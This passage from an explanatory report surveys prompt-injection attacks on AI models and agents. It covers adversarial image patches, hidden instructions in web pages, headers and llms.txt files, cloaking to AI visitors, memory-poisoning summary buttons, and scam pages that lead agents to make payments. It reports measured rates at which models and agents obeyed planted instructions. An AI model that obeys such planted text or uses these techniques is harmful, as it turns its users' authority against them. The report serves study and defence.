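where y* is an answer of the attacker's choice. Each pixel changes only slightly. The encoder combines many thousands of them, however, and small changes that all push its calculation in one direction can add up to a large effect. Human vision doesn't combine the pixels in the same way, so a person sees the original picture, perhaps with some grain.

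Researchers had used such changes for years to make image classifiers mislabel pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used them to plant instructions in two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. In one type of attack, the altered file made the model output a fixed text. A picture and a sound recording each made PandaGPT produce a phishing message. In the other type, the model's first reply contained an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Chatbots keep earlier replies in the context, so the model kept following this instruction when the user asked something else. The model could still answer questions about the picture, which helps the attacker because a user who got nonsense would probably start again.

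These examples showed only that the attack was possible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported no success rates and warned that repeating a test might give somewhat different conversations. Their method needed complete access to the model's parameters. They set no limit on how visible the changes could be, and some looked like damage from image processing. In the conversational attack, the user could also see the planted instruction in the model's first reply.

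Their paper did point out that a chatbot with no internet connection can still be attacked through pictures that its users supply from outside sources, such as a marketing email, a website or a job applicant's CV.

### Patches on a computer screen

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) extended image perturbations from chatbots to agents that control a whole computer. Their "malicious image patches" are altered regions of the screen. An attacker might post one on a social network or offer it as a wallpaper, and it takes effect when an agent's screenshot includes it. A patch has to work while filling only part of a cluttered screen, whereas in *Agent Smith*, a simulation of an image spreading among agents, each agent received an altered image directly as input.

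It also has to work after several stages of processing. The agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser finds the buttons, icons and text, draws a numbered box around each and writes a list describing them. Other software resizes the marked screenshot to fit the model. The model receives this image with the user's request, the developer's rules, notes on earlier steps and the parser's list, which came to about 4,000 tokens of text on the desktop and 5,200 on the social network. It replies with some reasoning and a short program of clicks and keystrokes, which the computer runs.

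The researchers tested this in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's simulated environment for such agents, mostly with the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision model. The patch took up about a seventh of the screenshot. They placed it either in the middle of a desktop background or in the first post of a feed on the social network Bluesky. They prepared the patches with one set of 12 ordinary tasks and tested them with another, drawing the tasks from 12 areas of computer use. One patch was designed to make the agent run a command that would exhaust the computer's memory, and another to make it open a pornographic website. A trial counted as a success only if the model reproduced the attacker's program exactly, so a trial in which the agent went wrong in some other way would not count.

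The results below cover both goals at two temperature settings. At temperature 0, a model always chooses its most probable next token. At 1, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which usually made the attack less reliable.

| Patch and test conditions | Desktop background | Social-media post |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for one request and screen; tested on the same ones | 100% | 100% |
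| Same patch, new requests | 33–91% | 31–100% |
| Same patch, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Prepared for many requests and screens; tested on new ones | 89–100% | 75–100% |
| Same patch, new requests and screens, different screen parser | 24–59% | 29–98% |

Patches prepared for a single screen never worked once the icons moved or the neighboring posts changed, as the zeros in the third row show. This result matters most for an attacker who wants to reach many agents with one picture, because no two users have the same screen. Preparing a patch on a varied collection of requests and screens largely solved this problem. Changing the parser, which alters both the boxes on the screenshot and the list the model reads, made the attack considerably less reliable but did not stop it.

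Agents usually come across a picture partway through a job, when the context already holds a record of what they have done. To test the attack under these conditions, Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarize the latest content on Bluesky, starting from an empty desktop. It reached the site in one to ten steps, except at a temperature of 1, where it failed in four of five runs. When they then inserted the patch into the screenshots, it succeeded in 61% to 100% of trials on screens used to prepare it and in 38% to 67% on new ones. The lower figures better indicate how the patch would perform in a real feed, but the researchers still assumed that the malicious post came first, so the tests don't show what a patch does further down the page, partly scrolled out of view.

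### Models the attacker did not prepare for

The agents that view a picture on a public feed run on many different models. Aichberger and colleagues prepared one desktop patch to work on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision: the 11-billion-parameter model with and without additional training to follow instructions, and the 90-billion-parameter model with that training. The patch succeeded in at least nine out of ten trials on these models, including with new requests and screens. A single image can therefore work on models of quite different sizes if the attacker has access to all of them while preparing it.

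They then tried the patch on the remaining version, the 90-billion-parameter model without the additional training. It made the attacker's program slightly more probable as an output, but not enough to hijack the agent. Since the patch didn't carry over even to a model so closely related to the others, there is little reason to expect it to work on a model from another company.

Aichberger and colleagues cite two other groups that met the same limit. In *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their altered images worked only on the models used to make them. Rando and colleagues reported the same for "early-fusion" models, which combine images and text differently. Aichberger and colleagues think newer techniques may improve transfer to other models, but leave this as an open problem. Chen and colleagues' altered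 recordings also failed to transfer.

For now, a perturbation mainly threatens agents built on models whose parameters are public. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered this condition realistic because capable models are released openly and closed ones could leak in a security breach. Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a low overall success rate would be serious, because if agents had hundreds of millions of users, one success in a million would compromise hundreds of systems. Their results suggest that, as with an altered podcast, nearly all the victims would be people whose agents ran a matching model. The number of victims would depend on how many people ran that model and had the picture on their screens.

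Legible text in an image is not tied to a particular model, because any agent that can read the words receives the instruction. An attacker also needs no access to a model's parameters to write it. A picture of a plain sentence could therefore reach a wider range of agents than a carefully altered photograph, but it is easier for a moderator or a text-reading filter to find. Agents still vary in whether they obey the instruction, as shown by Claude Sonnet's different behavior in three coding tools.

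### Resizing, recompression and cropping

Before an attacker's picture reaches the model, a website may recompress it, a browser may scale it to fit a window, and an agent may resize the screenshot. The effect of these steps depends on how the picture carries its instruction.

Words printed in an image usually stay readable after compression and moderate resizing, unless they are cropped out. Words that appear only when an image is shrunk are more fragile, because an image designed for one resizing method and target size may not produce them with another. If a website stores a smaller copy of the upload, the words may become visible to everyone in that copy or never appear at all. Trail of Bits lists several products on which the method worked, but this does not establish that a single file works on all of them.

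The experiments cover only one kind of perturbation, resizing. Aichberger and colleagues accounted for the agent's own resizing when they prepared their patches, and the success rates above include its effect. Those rates don't cover images that a website has already resized in some other way. The researchers suggest recompression, random cropping and blurring as defenses that "could partially suppress" the attack's effect, but they didn't measure this. They also didn't measure whether these operations make the agent less able to do its job, which might happen if small labels and buttons become blurred.

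In the social-media experiments, the researchers placed their patches directly in the screenshots, so they didn't test whether a patch would still work after a network had processed the upload, as happens with any real post. This limitation doesn't apply to Ghostcommit, because a code repository delivers an image file exactly as its author saved it.

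## Instructions hidden in web pages

Text written into a web page usually arrives intact, and any language model can read it, whereas an attacker who alters a picture has to allow for resizing, recompression and the particular model that will read it. The software that fetches the page may also give the model text that visitors don't see.

### How a page becomes model input

When a browser requests a page, the server sends back headers and a body. The headers are labelled lines of technical information, such as the file type, that the browser uses but does not display. The body contains HTML, which mixes the page's words with tags that mark headings, links and images. The HTML can also contain programmers' comments, metadata such as the summary a messaging app shows beside a link, and structured data for search engines. The browser applies the page's style rules, which set each element's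 color, size and position and can make it invisible. It then runs any scripts and draws the result, which is all the visitor sees.

An agent can take its input from any of these stages. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), some agents work from screenshots, so their view is close to a person's. Others read the HTML or the structure that the browser builds from it. Others use the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's buttons, links, headings and form fields that browsers produce for screen readers. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) says developers like this outline because the full HTML of a modern web application is too long to be practical, and the tree reduces each element to its role, label, description and state. But many sites don't label their controls properly, so the tree can omit things the agent needs. It also contains labels written for screen readers, which sighted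 visitors don't see.

The simplest way to turn a web page into text for a model is to strip out the tags and keep the words. This ignores the style rules, so white text on a white background looks the same as any other sentence. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tried it with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI readers. The text extractor dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. It kept the other four as ordinary text alongside the collection days, although three of them were invisible in a browser. Saxton's agents answered the question about bins, reported the four instructions and carried out none of them. The test used one page and one person's home system, so it shows how hidden text reaches a model but not how often models resist it.

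The conversion can also happen before the page reaches the agent. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, converts HTML to markdown, a plain-text format with simple formatting, when an AI system asks for it and the site has enabled the service. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (February 2026) announced the service, and its *Markdown for Agents* lists Claude Code and OpenCode as coding tools that already request markdown. A person who opens the same address still gets the HTML, so the person and the agent receive different versions even when the site owner doesn't intend them to differ.

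### Search rankings and comments

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes retrieval, the step in which an agent finds and opens a page, as the bottleneck of indirect prompt injection. It notes that most laboratory tests skip this step by placing the injected text directly in the model's context.

Studies of AI search engines suggest which pages many agents read. In the data behind *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Wikipedia received 3.6% of all citations and Reddit 1.6%, the largest share of any social platform. Climate bodies also ranked high, so these rankings probably reflect the questions asked. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found differences between products. Search GPT cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did so for 28%. Social platforms supplied 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews but only 0.1% of those in Search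 GPT. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that GPT models relied less on forums and social media than other search engines did.

A comment on a social platform could therefore reach many users of one product and almost none of another. The 100 domains that Search GPT cited most overlapped by only 24% with the 100 that AI Overviews cited most. Citations are an imperfect guide because a search engine may read pages it doesn't cite. If a user sends an agent to a particular site, the agent will also go there whatever the site's ranking.

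Attackers who can't get their own page to rank well can comment on one that already does. Browsers keep content from different websites apart, and sites remove code from users' comments so that it can't run in other visitors' browsers, but neither protection stops instructions written in ordinary language. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that flattening a page into one text or image erases the boundary between the site's own content and other people's. The model then can't reliably tell a shop's product description from a stranger's review below it.

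### Pages that only agents receive

A server can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people. Website operators have long done this to search engines, a practice known as cloaking. A search engine user who clicked the result could discover the deception, but an agent's user may see only the agent's answer.

Agents often give their name when they request a page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, used these names to look for cloaking. They requested pages as ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page for someone, and within a minute or two as an otherwise identical Chrome browser. Because headlines and advertisements change between visits anyway, they also compared several Chrome visits with one another and counted only differences larger than this normal variation.

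In October 2026, 21% of 4,705 popular sites refused ChatGPT-User, about 5% sent it different content, and 74% sent it the same page. Most of the differences had little to do with AI. A made-up research bot whose name mentioned no company also received different content on 2.9% of sites, often a shorter or simpler version that the site prepared for bots in general.

Only four sites sent AI visitors text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Two offered documentation for coding agents, and a third introduced its documentation to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored copy to the page it sent AI visitors, but not to the page it sent people or Google's search crawler. A user who asked an agent about the article could therefore get an answer influenced by an advertisement they would not have seen if they had opened the page themselves.

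These tests could have missed more selective cloaking. A server can check whether a visitor's network address belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic and show a special page only to genuine agents. Chen and colleagues could not send requests from those addresses. They used Anthropic's own fetcher to retrieve 326 pages, but this covers only one company and a small number of pages.

Some sites also address AI systems openly, through a public file that few people have a reason to read. About 17% of the 6,648 domains that returned a page had this file, llms.txt, which offers guidance to language models. On about 70 sites, it contained directives on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over other sources or which of its products to recommend. Chen and colleagues had models answer questions with and without these directives. Including a directive increased the share of answers that followed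 it by about seven percentage points, and telling the model that retrieved text was untrusted barely changed this effect.

### Searching 1.2 billion URLs

Chen and colleagues found wording typical of instructions to AI on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to browsers. A crawl that collects one version of each page can therefore find most such instructions, provided that it also checks text the browser doesn't display. Khodayari and colleagues ran this kind of crawl in a study published in April 2026.

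Their main source was the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of it, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers and can find ones that no page links to.

Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched for all of them at once, because running a language model over every page would have cost too much at this scale. Many matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials and news articles that quote an injection to explain it. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, examined samples and representative pages, and checked the unresolved cases one by one. They kept a match only if it functioned as an instruction to a model. Matches in response headers counted automatically, because such phrases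 have no ordinary use there.

| Source | Matches | Confirmed instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| Combined | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 in Common Crawl, the only one of their sources that indicates how common such instructions are. Their Censys and Shodan results include only responses that already matched a search phrase. These results account for most of the 2,042 hosts and provide examples of other instructions, but they can't be used to estimate how often instructions occur. Dividing all 15,387 instructions by the 1.2 billion URLs would therefore overstate the rate.

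In other respects the rate is a minimum, because the search could not find instructions in other languages, in pictures or in unfamiliar wording, or planted false claims that contain no instructions. Common Crawl also contains little from behind login pages, such as social media feeds. The rate may also have changed since the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

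The instructions were highly repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them by shared wording into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the instructions. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times, while 144 templates appeared only once. Almost all the instructions (99%) told the model to abandon its current task, partly because many of the search phrases were themselves commands to disregard earlier instructions. The search would probably have missed a politely worded request to favor one product.

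Planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, which suggests that many are on pages few agents open. But job listings and shopping sites had raised rates even near the top of the ranking. Across all three sources, site owners had put 78.4% of the instructions in their own content. Another 20.1% were in content hosted on someone else's platform, and 1.4% came from user interactions.

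### Where the instructions were and how long they stayed

About half of the instructions, 7,887, were in response headers, mostly in non-standard fields whose names address AI systems. Another 1,996 were in structured data, 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata. Browsers display none of these, so about 70% of the instructions were invisible to people viewing the pages.

The remaining 4,608 were in HTML elements that a browser could display. Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in January 2026 to check whether each element was visible. The page's styling or layout hid 2,703 of them, most often through low contrast, overlapping elements or a position outside the visible part of the page. Only 236 were visible. Another 1,583 were no longer on their pages, and 86 could not be checked because the pages did not load.

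About 87% of the instructions were not visible to people, or 98% excluding those that had disappeared or were on unreachable pages. Some of this text may only have been faint, because the test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. That ratio is a minimum from accessibility guidelines, and many people can read text slightly below it. The percentages also describe this collection better than the web as a whole, because at least four-fifths of the hosts with instructions in their headers came from the targeted searches of Censys and Shodan.

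Khodayari and colleagues then used the Internet Archive to see how long the instructions found in Common Crawl had been there. Of the 8,620 pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already carried an instruction. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 93.1% for copies from three months earlier. Many instructions therefore stay up long enough for many agents to read them. But these figures leave out pages whose instructions were removed before October 2025. Ordinary page text seems to change faster. About a third of the instructions in HTML elements were gone by January, some because a listing had closed.

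### Disruption, deterrence and promotion

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by meaning and labelled the groups by hand. One instruction could have several aims, so the numbers below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 |
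| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were requests for useless output, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times. Only 157 were meant to make the system run a damaging command. In the thirteen data-theft attempts, the attacker asked for the developer's hidden instructions or for secrets such as passwords and keys. Theft attempts may be more common in places the search did not cover, since a careful attacker has good reason to avoid stock phrases and to show the text only to selected visitors.

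Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had instructions of both kinds. Some instructions combine the two in a single text, with a request for random numbers followed by a ban on AI companies training on the page. Much of the apparent sabotage is probably site owners trying to spoil their pages for scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk.

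Site owners have few reliable ways to refuse automated visitors. They usually rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that bots should stay out of, but compliance is voluntary. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) notes that owners may want to opt out for privacy or legal reasons and that some scrapers ignore the file. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that many AI companies' crawlers follow it but web agents often do not. Bots can also change the name they announce, and their operators can pay people to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. An instruction in a header is very easy to add and affects only visitors that read it.

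Instructions meant to identify bots are more precise. Most of them, 2,499, are requests for an AI reader to include a particular phrase in its reply. They appear in places like sign-up forms, forums and job advertisements, and a form that comes back with the phrase was probably filled in by a machine. Another 598 are traps meant to make the agent contact a certain address or otherwise reveal itself. In recruitment, employers use hidden instructions to try to detect automated applications, and candidates' pages on 23 hosts contained instructions for screening software to favor those candidates.

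Hidden instructions can harm an agent's user even when the site owner has good reasons for including them. Someone who asks an agent to summarize one page may get random numbers because the owner wanted to deter a company that copies millions of pages. The owner's server often can't distinguish between the two kinds of visitor.

### How often models followed the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials to test whether models obey the planted instructions. They removed duplicate instructions, chose one page for each remaining instruction, and drew 100 of those pages at random. They had 13 models summarize every page in four different representations, and read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction and whether it had pointed it out.

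The plain text contained only the page's words. The markup version kept the HTML, including its tags, scripts and comments, and the raw response also included the headers. The snapshot was a structured outline of the page that browser-automation software produced after loading it.

| Page representation | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
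| HTML markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to lost context. A model that receives markup can see that a sentence comes from a comment or an invisible element, so the sentence seems less like part of the article. In plain text, the same sentence may appear between two ordinary paragraphs.

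Some of the rates are low partly because models failed to answer, which protects the user from the attack but doesn't help with the task. Markup and raw responses were much longer than the other versions and exceeded some models' input limits. Failure explains only part of the difference, however. Excluding failed runs raises obedience to about 1.4% for markup and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text, and snapshots also had a low rate even though they rarely caused failures. This adjustment may be too small, because long inputs caused the most trouble for small models, which were also the most obedient.

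The 3.9% figure for plain text may understate how often models obeyed the instructions they received. Extracting the text removes headers and comments, so any of the 100 instructions placed there never reached the models.

Across all representations, small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 4.2% of instructions, compared with 1.2% for large open models, 0.6% for medium-sized ones and 0.6% for the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. In plain text, the rate for small models was 8.0%. The differences among the other three groups rest on few cases, because the closed models obeyed in only five of 800 runs. The closed models also pointed out the instruction most often, in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six runs, the model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

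The test covers only part of an agent's work, reading a page and writing about it. The models had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would send an email or change an account. Some of the instructions were poorly suited to the task, such as a phrase meant to expose automated job applications, which has little effect on a model that isn't applying for a job. A complete agent might be more vulnerable because it takes many steps and can do more, or less vulnerable because its developer has added safeguards.

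### Agents that start an injected task but don't finish it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested complete agents on working copies of GitLab, a platform for software projects, and of a forum like Reddit, both cut off from the real internet. The simulated attacker could write posts, comments and reports of software problems, like any user, but could not change the layout or edit other people's text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the benchmark as 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on the forum, combined with ordinary requests to post a comment or upvote a post. The goals included deleting a project and changing the email address on the user's account.

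The benchmark measures separately whether the agent was diverted from the user's request and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often struggled to achieve the attacker's goal. The most frequently diverted agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1, achieved it in about 17% of trials. An agent based on GPT-4o that read pages as text was diverted in 32% of trials and achieved the attacker's goal in about 1%. Some agents returned to the user's request partway through the attack, and others clicked on unrelated parts of the page.

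Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", and it's poor protection because it disappears as agents improve. Of the agents they tested, the one running on o1 was best at ordinary tasks on these sites and also completed the most attacks. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer agents can carry out much longer tasks, so one that accepts a planted instruction is more likely to complete it.

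WASP's diversion rates are many times higher than the obedience rates for instructions from the live web, but the two tests measure different things. The WASP researchers wrote their instructions to hijack agents, and in the main tests the attacker knew what the user had asked for. Someone writing a public page usually has to guess this, although a request to comment is a fairly safe guess on a page that reports a software fault. WASP may also understate the danger. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could post the GitLab comment the user requested without reading the description that contained the injection.

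A newer benchmark, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested six leading models on tasks such as managing email and professional networking. The agents were susceptible to planted instructions in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

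## Attacks found on live sites

Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in their crawl came from site owners, many of whom wanted to spoil their pages for scrapers or expose bots. In 2026, several security teams looked for instructions with more harmful aims in links, web pages, response headers and email. Nearly all of these teams work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to present the threat as serious. They mostly examined the planted text rather than the agents that read it, so they learned more about what attackers wanted than about what the attacks achieved.

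### Buttons that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory

Some websites have a button that offers to summarize the page with AI, which links to the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were adding a second request to these links, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Assistants with a memory keep this information between conversations, so someone who clicks the button on a software company's blog could get a biased answer weeks later when asking which software to buy.

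Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different examples from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive examples put complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Companies need little skill to do this because free tools generate the buttons. Their makers advertise the tools as a way to get cited by AI.

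The added request arrives in the user's own message, so even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's words from a web page's would treat the request as the user's. Microsoft advises users to check what their assistant has stored, which can reveal the planted entry. It also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may give more weight to what strangers write in that site's comment section.

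The companies targeted several major assistants. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that some previously reported behaviors no longer occurred. It counted distinct prompts, not clicks or altered memories, and did not identify anyone who had acted on a planted recommendation. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner investing company reserves in cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

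### Scam pages written for AI reviewers

Other attackers have tried to get past AI systems that check content before people see it. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes nobody had found such an attempt in use before.

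AI ad reviewers are easier to reach than most agents because they read whatever an advertiser submits, while an attacker targeting shopping agents has to wait for them to find the page. A scammer also gains directly from deceiving an ad reviewer, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad-checking system in use.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company's researchers found scripts containing instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems. The scripts were on Workers, a Cloudflare service that runs customers' programs.

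Unit 42 described 12 other cases from data that its company's security products collect. Four sought money: one told agents to buy running shoes, one to subscribe to a paid plan, one to make a donation and one to send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Two asked agents to delete data, and one also tried to crash the computer. Another asked for a company's contact details. A copy of a betting site asked AI systems to recommend it as the official site, and a spa asked for reviews with nothing negative in them. The remaining three were a job candidate's request for a favorable assessment and two requests for useless output.

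Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which techniques succeed. A crude one-line request to delete a database therefore counts as "critical", even if no agent would obey it. Across all its detections, 28.6% of the aims were to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to bypass content moderation. Unit 42 doesn't give the total, so 14.2% could be a handful of pages or hundreds.

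In Unit 42's data, plain visible text was the most common way of delivering an instruction, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that very few instructions were visible. These proportions evidently depend heavily on where researchers look and what they search for.

### Two searches published in the same week of April

Google searched Common Crawl, the same public archive that Khodayari and colleagues used. Each monthly edition contains two to three billion pages, mostly from the English-speaking web. Google's researchers first searched for typical injection phrases, then used the company's Gemini model to classify each match as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and checked the results by hand.

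Many of the initial matches were harmless quotations, as in Khodayari and colleagues' search. Unit 42's article would probably match such a search, since it begins with a request that AI agents not follow its examples.

The genuine instructions included pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI agents stay away. Some were meant to be helpful, such as those adding context to AI summaries of their pages. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading, which could waste their time and their operators' money.

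Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it showed was a site author's experiment. It did not see significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. Several sites had instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought the one it showed was unlikely to work. It attributed most of what it found to individuals who seemed to be running experiments or pranks.

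This search also produced the 32% rise in malicious cases that Khodayari and colleagues cite. Google didn't say how many cases it found in November 2025 or February 2026. A 32% rise could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000, which would call for very different responses. Some of the change may also come from the crawl, because editions of the archive don't contain the same set of pages. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated because agents can now do more and attackers can automate more of their work. That forecast is plausible, but it rests mainly on this reasoning, since the percentage alone can't support it.

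The security company Forcepoint published ten examples that week. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, lists four stock phrases that led the company's researchers to suspicious pages but does not say how many pages they searched. The examples differ in what an agent would need in order to comply:

| What the instruction sought | Examples | What the agent would need |
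|---|---|---|
| A payment or donation | 2 | Access to a payment account |
| Deletion of files | 1 | Permission to run commands |
| A secret key for an online service | 1 | Access to such keys |
| A visit to the site's administration page | 1 | A browser, and a login to do any harm |
| A refusal to answer | 2 | Only the ability to write an answer |
| Promotion of the site or its author | 2 | Only the ability to write an answer |
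| Other unwanted content in the answer | 1 | Only the ability to write an answer |

Half the instructions could therefore affect an assistant that has no tools, though the worst result would be a useless or slanted answer. The request for a secret key may not be a serious theft attempt, because it also tells the assistant not to reveal a "flag", the usual word for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle.

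One of the ten sites, which contained a request for agents to send $5,000, is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' totals would count at least one attack twice.

Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but the evidence consists of text on web pages, and no example shows an agent complying. Sewani also infers from wording shared between sites that organized groups are using common tools, but site owners copying an amusing line from one another would also produce shared wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two reports, notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

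Both searches began with familiar phrases, so, like Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, they could miss attacks that use uncommon wording, as Google acknowledges of its own method. The attacks they found are the easiest to find, and their low sophistication may not be typical of the rest.

### Zscaler's two campaigns

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns that were harder to dismiss as pranks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attackers first manipulated search rankings so that agents would find their pages. Most laboratory tests skip the step of getting agents to the page. The manipulated rankings also bring human visitors to the same pages.

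The first campaign targeted coding agents. On a fake documentation page for a software library, the attacker claimed that the agent had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error, and gave it instructions for paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The key was worthless. Programmers sometimes need to pay for software, so the request fits the agent's task much better than an abrupt order to send $5,000 to a stranger. A $3 charge could also fall below a spending limit that would stop a larger one. The attacker also used the site to try to cheat human developers.

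SC Media adds that Zscaler traced the campaign to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The account had ten repositories connected to malicious websites, which prompted agents to make other small payments, such as to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. The link to one account and the requests for money on every site are better evidence of a deliberate business than shared wording is.

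The second campaign used a fake site with a web address resembling that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the fake site as the authoritative one and contained instructions for AI systems to rank it first. This attack could work even if the AI had no access to money, because an assistant could recommend the site to a user, who might then enter login details there.

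Zscaler built its own agent and tested it on the sites with 26 language models. Four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none of the models did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. An assistant that looked up the real address independently might therefore resist this attack even if it didn't recognize the injection.

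These tests show that the payment page could deceive some models. About 15% of the models paid, but that figure doesn't measure the share of agents at risk, because some models have far more users than others and commercial products add their own safeguards. Zscaler made the payments in its own isolated test environment, and neither account of its research identifies a customer who paid.

### Header messages and phishing mail in October

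*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents, searched the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. The company found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems, but only 30 of them attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks.

Most of the other sites, 7,271 in all, pointed AI systems to another resource, usually the site's llms.txt file. A week later, Signals Corps reported that it had searched these files on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two. As a security vendor, Signals Corps has little to gain from publishing such low numbers, so they are more credible than high ones would be.

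They also show that injection attempts in headers are rare in an ordinary crawl, unlike in Khodayari and colleagues' results from Censys and Shodan. The full September edition probably contains more than 30 sites with injection attempts, but multiplying 30 by ten could overstate the total because one site's pages may be spread throughout the archive.

Andrews also shows that a crude detector can easily exaggerate the problem. Another 1,709 sites matched the company's AI-related keywords but didn't address AI systems, and a detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

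On 139 sites, a header recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and on 136 of them it had. Such a server could show AI bots different content from what it shows people, which is called cloaking, but the header alone doesn't show that it does.

Signals Corps put instructions in its own headers and tested three Claude models on them in Claude Code. The models detected the instructions but by default did not act on them. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. Nine runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show how a harmless-sounding request can give a website the user's authority.

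On 7 October, the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing email that targeted both the recipient and the assistant that summarizes their inbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The email looked like internal correspondence from a public-sector organization and had an attachment that would lead to malware or stolen passwords. If the recipient overlooked the email, hidden text could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

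The attacker loses little if the assistant ignores the hidden text, because the ordinary lure still works on the person. Adding hidden text may therefore be attractive even if assistants rarely follow it. Its effect is also difficult to measure, because the summary, the email or both may have persuaded the recipient to open the attachment.

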